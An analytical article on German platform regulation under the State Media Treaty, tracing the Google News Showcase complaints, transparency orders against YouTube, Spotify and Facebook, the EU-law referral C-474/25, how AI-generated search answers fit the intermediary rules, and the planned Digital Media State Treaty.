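The statute gives regulators factors to weigh when assessing discrimination. To decide whether a departure from the criteria is systematic, they consider its duration, regularity and repetition, and whether it was planned. Legal duties, technical constraints and the protection of the service's integrity can justify a departure. Schulz and Dreyer asked in 2018 for legal duties to be accepted as a justification, although the treaty's official reasons had already accepted them before the statute did.

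A publisher has to give reasons for its complaint and should support it with evidence, such as a suitable study or an analysis of how easily people can find its content. Under the 2021 draft, the publisher was also expected to show that the service had especially high influence, but under the final version it should do so only where possible. The authorities also dropped a rule that would have made publishers pay for unfounded complaints. Both changes help small publishers, who can rarely afford research on an algorithm.

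### How the statute treats the institute's points

The duty to state optimisation goals matches the institute's advice on aims, and the authorities kept it despite Bitkom's objection. They also followed the advice to keep the rules on discrimination abstract and develop them case by case. Dreyer and Schulz gave that advice because one service can combine a search function, a personal feed and an editorial selection, so rules for each type of service would soon have gaps. The authorities must review the statute at least every three years.

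The statute only partly solves the problem of informing both users and regulators. The public text has to give an average user a basic understanding. Regulators do not have to rely on that simplified explanation, because they can demand all internal documentation on the criteria, their weighting and the algorithms, question the employees who set the criteria, and require a sworn statement. But the legal test remains whether the company departed from the criteria it published or should have published. If it published too little, the regulator must first work out what a complete list would have contained.

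The statute leaves two other problems open. For especially high influence, it refers to market position and to figures such as reach, user numbers and time spent on the service, which resembles the institute's second approach, potential influence. But it sets no threshold, so a court would still have to decide how much is enough. It also defines obstruction as impairing access to journalistic content or the ease of finding it, but sets no standard for how easy the content should be to find.

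Dreyer and Schulz had found no good way to count users for the threshold of one million either. Companies have the best figures but also an interest in the result, and an external counter would record how people use the service. The statute relies on the companies' figures. A company that claims to be below the threshold has a month to substantiate its figures when a regulator asks.

### The health ministry case

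The first complaints came years before the statute. In November 2020 Google began to prominently display boxes with information from the Federal Ministry of Health's website when users searched for illnesses. MA HSH opened a case on 17 December 2020, less than six weeks after the treaty came into force. Publishers of health journalism could lose readers to a government website that Google placed above the ordinary ranking.

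In February 2021 the Munich Regional Court ended the display by granting an injunction under competition law to NetDoktor, a commercial health website. The court considered the cooperation between Google and the ministry an agreement that restricted competition. Schulz and Dankert had argued in 2016 that competition law helps little with how a service sorts its results. Competition law worked in this case because NetDoktor could challenge an agreement and did not have to prove what an algorithm had done.

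The case is a weak test of the institute's predictions about proof, because anyone could see the boxes, and Google and the ministry had announced their cooperation. Dreyer and Schulz's doubts were about disadvantages hidden among hundreds of changing signals.

### Google News Showcase

Most of the complaints concerned Google News Showcase, a service within Google News that started in 2020. Publishers that meet Google's criteria can present a selection of their articles there, and Google pays them for it. In June 2021 regulators dismissed four complaints about the service.

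MA HSH's *Bericht 2024* reports more than 50 further complaints in 2023, mainly from small local publishers. The complainants objected that Google had rejected them for reasons such as insufficient reach, although local titles matter as much to diversity of opinion as large ones. In March 2024 the ZAK, the authorities' joint decision-making body, told Google that it agreed with the complainants and gave the company a chance to remedy the problem. Since August 2024 Google has reserved additional places for local and new titles.

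The regulator decided a second test case in Google's favor in 2025. Google admits only publications that focus on news of public interest from politics and current affairs. According to MA HSH's *Bericht 2025*, the regulator found that this condition is legitimate and that rejecting a publication for failing to meet it is not discrimination. It closed seven other complaints on the same basis and opened a new case on whether the way Google pays participating publishers could discriminate against some of them.

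By December 2025, 28 of the more than 50 complaints had ended. Some ended because Google admitted the publishers, others because the publishers stopped cooperating or a test case had settled the point.

These cases provide little information about § 94, because MA HSH treated Showcase as a media platform under § 82. This fits the treaty's definitions, since Google chooses the publishers and combines their content into a package. § 82 gives journalistic offerings equal opportunities to get onto a platform and prohibits unequal treatment without an objective reason. It does not require especially high influence, so regulators never had to prove the condition that Dreyer and Schulz expected to fail in court. The statute does not cover these cases either, because it applies only to intermediaries.

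The regulators also did not have to examine a ranking. A minimum reach is a fixed rule that they can read and assess. A publisher knows when Google has rejected it, but may never find out why a search engine has moved it from third place to thirtieth. The Showcase cases therefore did not test the predictions about changing algorithms, sampling and the two readers.

The cases do fit Schulz and Dreyer's 2018 argument that regulators can check access to a network objectively but have no comparable standard for a ranking. On access, MA HSH and the ZAK reached clear findings both for and against discrimination, and Google changed its rules within five months of the first. The 2025 decision also resembles the institute's example of a service that favours quality, because a general criterion can exclude many publishers without discriminating against them. But the regulators applied that reasoning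 to admission, which Google either grants or refuses, whereas a search engine has to decide the position of every result.

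## Transparency orders, the dispute over EU law and AI search answers, 2023 to 2026

The Google News Showcase cases were about which publishers Google admits. Regulators enforced the treaty's other main duty, transparency, through separate orders under § 93. In 2022 the state media authorities surveyed 3,000 internet users in Germany and concluded that Google Search, YouTube and other large services were doing too little to comply. According to heise's *State Media Treaty before ECJ*, information on how the services select content was often hard to find and sometimes hard to understand.

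### The three orders

MA HSH issued the first order on 28 June 2023, against Google's Irish company over YouTube. YouTube published information about its recommendations, but users needed several clicks to reach it. The regulator also found it unclear whether and how users could learn how the service gathers, selects and presents content. It gave Google four weeks to improve. Etteldorf (2023) pointed out in *German media regulator urges YouTube to comply with transparency obligations* that no German regulator had used the 2020 rules against a global intermediary before. She thought YouTube was clearly a video-sharing platform, a different category, but the regulator treated it as an intermediary.

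The second order, of 31 July 2024, came from the media authority of Berlin and Brandenburg (mabb) and concerned Spotify. Spotify counts as an intermediary under the treaty because, besides music, it carries journalistic podcasts made by others. The Berlin Administrative Court described the case in its later request to the EU Court of Justice, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (Verwaltungsgericht Berlin, 2025). mabb had examined Spotify's Android, iOS, Windows and macOS apps as they stood on 24 June 2024 and found that their information did not fully meet the requirements. mabb gave Spotify four weeks to put complete information in the apps, where users could easily notice it and reach it directly.

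MA HSH then issued an order concerning Facebook in October 2024. Schmitz-Berndt (2026), in *Facebook must fulfil transparency obligations under the German State Media Treaty*, reports that users could not easily find Facebook's "Transparency Centre" or open it directly. Only the app offered an explanation headed "Why am I seeing this post?", and a court later described its content as superficial and empty.

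The faults on YouTube and Facebook mainly concerned where information was placed and how clear it was, which a regulator can check by using the service. MA HSH did not have to prove for either order that a published criterion was false. The orders therefore tested the easier part of the transparency rules and did not address the problem of constantly changing algorithms, which Dreyer and Schulz had raised in 2020.

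### Opposite interim rulings

Spotify sued on 26 August 2024 and Meta, Facebook's owner, on 30 October. Both argued that § 93 violates EU law and asked the courts to suspend the orders until the main cases were decided. Such interim proceedings allow only a summary examination. The courts in Berlin and Schleswig agreed that this was not enough to settle the questions of EU law but disagreed about what should happen in the meantime.

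The Berlin court suspended the Spotify order on 17 December 2024. According to heise's *Spotify versus the media authorities*, the judges saw no need for haste, because the regulators had taken two years to decide that Spotify was an intermediary.

The Schleswig Administrative Court refused Meta's request in June 2025, and the Higher Administrative Court of Schleswig-Holstein upheld the refusal on 18 December. The higher court emphasised Facebook's central role in shaping public opinion. It linked the platform's growing influence to a business model that relies on advertising and therefore on reaching more users as fast as possible. The court therefore considered transparency especially important to prevent a one-sided selection of content, and found that the public interest in transparency outweighed Meta's economic interests.

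Meta had updated its information on 4 June 2025 and argued that the new version complied. The court saw strong indications that it did not. The court's decision is final, so Meta has to comply for now. The court left the questions of EU law to the main case, where the judges can refer them to the EU Court of Justice.

For now, the same provision binds Meta but not Spotify. The different results are defensible, since far more public debate takes place on Facebook than in Spotify's podcasts. But the Berlin court's reasoning about delay would have helped Meta too, because MA HSH acted against Facebook almost four years after the treaty came into force.

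### Does the country-of-origin principle bar § 93?

On 10 July 2025 the Berlin court suspended its main case and referred two questions to the EU Court of Justice, which registered them as C-474/25. If the EU court finds on either question that EU law conflicts with § 93, the Berlin court may not apply § 93 to Spotify.

The first question concerns the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under its country-of-origin principle, an online service is governed by the law of the member state where it is established. Other member states may not restrict it for reasons within the "coordinated field", the area of law that the directive covers. Spotify is a Swedish provider, but the treaty applies to any intermediary intended for use in Germany. Dreyer and Schulz had pointed out the problem with EU law in August 2020, before the treaty took effect.

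The Berlin court thought that § 93 falls within the coordinated field, because it regulates how a provider conducts its business. It also found that none of the directive's ordinary exceptions applied. That leaves Article 1(6), under which the directive does not affect national measures that protect pluralism, provided they respect Community law (as EU law was then called).

The court accepted that § 93 has this purpose. Users who know how a service selects content can notice when it disadvantages journalism, report the problem and look for information elsewhere. The parties disagree about what the clause allows:

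- **Spotify** argues that Article 1(6) only clarifies the importance of pluralism. A national measure must respect Community law, and the country-of-origin principle is a central part of that law.
- **The European Commission** takes much the same view. Pluralism is a factor that member states can consider when they regulate, but they remain bound by the directive.
- **mabb** argues that "Community law" here means EU law outside the directive. It would be odd for the directive to leave a measure unaffected and also require the measure to comply with the directive. mabb adds that the EU has no power to legislate on diversity of opinion.

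The Commission's position did not surprise the states. The Commission had first raised doubts on 27 April 2020, one day before the states finished signing the treaty, and it repeated them on 17 June 2021, after the media authorities had submitted their draft statute.

The judges saw difficulties with both readings of Article 1(6). Article 1(5) of the directive already lists fields to which it "does not apply". If lawmakers had wanted to exclude pluralism, they could have added it there instead of writing a separate clause in different words. The EU Court also reads exceptions to the country-of-origin principle narrowly. But if Article 1(6) exempts nothing, it has no clear purpose. Germany could then impose diversity rules only on services established in Germany, and would have to accept all others without the power to supervise them.

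This last point matters most in practice because Google and Meta run their European services from Ireland. A ruling for Spotify could mean that § 93 no longer applies to the companies the states mainly had in mind. It would also threaten the ban on discrimination in § 94, which applies to foreign services through the same provision.

### Does Article 27 of the DSA leave room for § 93?

The second question is whether the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online services, already settles the matter. Its Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Spotify considers this rule exhaustive, but mabb replies that the DSA cannot block national measures for pluralism.

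Spotify also disputed that it is an "online platform" in the DSA's sense, even though it relied on a rule for online platforms. The Berlin court saw no reason to doubt that Spotify is one, because it stores podcasts for the people who upload them and distributes them to the public.

The court also considered a middle option, under which § 93 would continue to apply only where its requirements differ from those of Article 27. This could preserve much of what regulators have enforced so far. Article 27 allows a company to put its explanation in the terms and conditions, which few people read, while § 93 requires information that users can easily notice and reach directly. The orders on YouTube and Facebook depended largely on that difference.

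Meta makes a similar argument but relies on more laws. It cites Article 14 of the DSA, on terms and conditions, and the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which requires services such as search engines to be transparent towards companies that depend on them. Dreyer and Schulz warned in 2020 that this overlap was a problem for users, and it has since become an argument in court against the German rule.

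Both sides can draw on the European Media Freedom Act of 2024. Spotify cites its recitals, according to which media pluralism is essential to the internal market and diverging national rules restrict free movement. This suggests that the EU has some power in the field. In June 2025 the states published draft amendments, the Rundfunkkommission's *Synopse mit Blick auf mögliche medienrechtliche Anpassungen an europarechtliche Bestimmungen*, which add a sentence to § 94 noting that a procedural rule in Article 18(4) of the Act also applies to very large online platforms. In the explanatory notes, the states argue that the Act otherwise leaves the German rules on intermediaries untouched because the two sets of rules address different companies and have different content, but the EU Court could disagree.

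### Two EU judgments from 2026

No judgment in C-474/25 was known by early December 2026, but the EU Court had decided two related cases. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2026-7* (2026) reports on both.

On 16 June 2026 the Court's Grand Chamber ruled on French measures that required pornographic websites to verify their users' age and restricted what driving-assistance services may show about police checks. Two Czech companies had challenged the age checks under the country-of-origin principle. The Court read the coordinated field broadly, so even general criminal and traffic laws can fall within it when they regulate how an online service operates.

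A member state may still depart from the principle for reasons such as public policy or public security, but only in a certain way:

1. It first asks the member state where the service is established to act.
2. It notifies that state and the Commission of what it intends to do.
3. It then adopts a measure against a particular service that endangers the protected aim, and may not impose a general duty on all foreign providers.

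Only in urgent cases can it skip the first two steps.

This strengthens Spotify's position. After such a broad reading of the coordinated field, mabb can hardly argue that a duty to publish information in an app falls outside it, unless Article 1(6) excludes that duty. The exception does not cover § 93 either, because § 93 imposes a general duty on every intermediary above the user threshold. But the French measures concerned the protection of minors and criminal investigations. Pluralism is covered by a separate clause of the directive, Article 1(6), whose meaning is still unsettled.

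The other judgment is more encouraging for the states. On 12 May 2026 the Court upheld Italian rules on payments from online services to press publishers, which Meta had challenged. Italy may require the services to disclose the information needed to calculate a fair payment, and may forbid them from making press content less visible in search results during negotiations. A national rule on the visibility of journalism can therefore be compatible with EU law. However, Italy was implementing an EU copyright directive that gives member states wide discretion, and § 93 has no comparable basis.

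The Italian case also bears on Schulz and Dreyer's 2018 concern that a search engine might in effect have to buy licences from publishers. The Court held that a service owes publishers nothing if it neither uses nor intends to use their publications, so a company is free to do without the content, at least under copyright law.

New EU legislation could also end the dispute. In 2024 heise pointed to the planned review of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. If the EU adopted rules like Germany's, Sweden itself would have to apply them to Spotify.

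### Why AI answers strain the definition

An intermediary presents other people's journalism. A traditional search results page does this with a list of links, while an AI answer combines information from several sources into a new text. If someone asks why a city council rejected a new tram line, the answer may draw on three local newspapers without reproducing a sentence from any of them.

Arguably, the company still selects and presents journalism in condensed form. But the words are no longer the newspapers' own, and the reader may not be able to tell which paper contributed what. Schulz and Dankert assumed in their 2016 analysis that intermediaries leave content unchanged. A company that generates answers chooses the sources and also determines what the reader learns from them, which brings it closer to a publisher.

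The word "also" in the definition means that a search engine that places an AI answer above its links remains an intermediary because of the links. It is less clear whether its duties extend to the answer. A chatbot that gives no links is the hardest case, since little of what it does could be called presenting other people's content.

The two main duties are also difficult to apply. Under § 93, a company would presumably have to explain how it selects the sources for an answer, much as it would explain a ranking, but stating how much weight each source had in the final wording is harder. Under § 94, a newspaper can compare its position in a list of results with its competitors' positions. A generated text has no positions, so the newspaper could only show that the answers regularly omit it or use its reporting without credit.

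If AI answers are the company's own content, they fall outside the rules on intermediaries, but the company may bear more responsibility for them. EU law is moving in a similar direction for ordinary platforms. The Grand Chamber held in June 2026 that a service has a degree of control over users' content if its algorithms determine how and in what order that content is distributed. Such a service may lose the liability exemption for hosts.

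### The planned Digital Media State Treaty

The states now want to regulate AI services explicitly. On 12 February 2025, their broadcasting commission (Rundfunkkommission) instructed its officials to prepare reforms. The officials presented their ideas that October in a discussion paper, *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025), which recommended further work on its proposals.

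On 3 July 2026 the government of Schleswig-Holstein informed its parliament of preparations for a ninth treaty amending the states' media treaties, in *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). The commission adopted a draft on 17 September, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Einigung auf neuen Staatsvertrag für die digitale Medienwelt* (2026). The draft is to cover providers of AI-based information systems, taz reported the same day in *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026). Media supervision is also meant to reach podcasts, YouTube channels and social networks, according to a news agency report in Der Aktionär, *Neue Medienwelt, neue Regeln* (2026).

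The largest change is the postponed reform of media concentration law, which Schulz and Dreyer had criticised in 2018 for leaving out intermediaries. According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), a trade union magazine's report on the consultation draft, the new system would cover television, radio, the press and online media as well as platforms and AI providers. It would work in two stages:

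- A new council of five experts and five members of the media authorities determines a company's revenue in Germany from advertising and distribution. The draft sets a threshold of four billion euros, but the states have not agreed on the figure.
- Above the threshold, the law presumes that the company has dominant power over opinion. The company can rebut this before the heads of the 14 media authorities or a smaller decision-making chamber.

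The draft also refers to revenue from journalistic content. This could matter a great deal for platforms and AI companies, because a search engine may earn billions from advertising in Germany but little of it from its own journalism.

Companies could reduce the revenue that counts towards the threshold by contributing to diversity. They would receive a percentage discount if they made it especially easy to find "public value" content, meaning content of particular value to society. Broadcasting a regional programme window, or one produced by an independent third party, would halve the revenue counted. Such an incentive is milder than a duty to promote certain content because it leaves the decision to the company, but it would still push other content down, as in Schulz and Dreyer's Oman example.

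The sharpest criticism comes from Georgios Gounalakis, who chairs KEK, the commission that now decides concentration cases. The new council would replace KEK and only advise on the final decision. Gounalakis sees no reason to abolish a body that combines academic and practical knowledge, and doubts that decisions would become faster. He also objects that revenue alone does not measure power over opinion, which also depends on factors such as the means of distribution and the target audience. And the Federal Constitutional Court requires the states to prevent such power from arising, but the draft has no means of stopping dangerous developments early.

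The government of Rhineland-Palatinate, which leads the broadcasting commission, replies that the council's expertise will still inform each case. Two media lawyers also defend the change. Jan Christopher Kalbhenn expects quicker and more legally secure decisions, though he regrets the loss of independent experts as a counterweight. Jörg Frederik Ferreau points out that the states' heads of government currently appoint KEK's experts, so the heads of the media authorities are, if anything, further from the state than those experts are.

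Gounalakis's point about revenue matters most for intermediaries. Revenue is easier to establish than the "especially high influence" that § 94 requires, and using it avoids the dispute over how to measure an algorithm's effect on opinion. But a revenue criterion can miss a service that earns little even though many people use it for news, which may be the case for a new AI provider.

Industry welcomed the plan to modernise the rules. VAUNET, the association of private broadcasters, saw it as an important stimulus for the future of its members' services, and Bitkom (2026) said adapting the treaty to the digital media world was overdue. HBI again took part in the consultation. In November 2026 Schulz and Dreyer, with Jasmin Hamid Habib, Matthias Kettemann and Tobias Mast, published a statement on the draft, *Stellungnahme zum Digitalen Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2*.

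The draft still needs the agreement of all 16 governments and their parliaments. New duties for platforms and AI providers established elsewhere in the EU would also raise the question that the Berlin court has put to the EU Court. The states may have to finish the treaty before the EU Court answers it.
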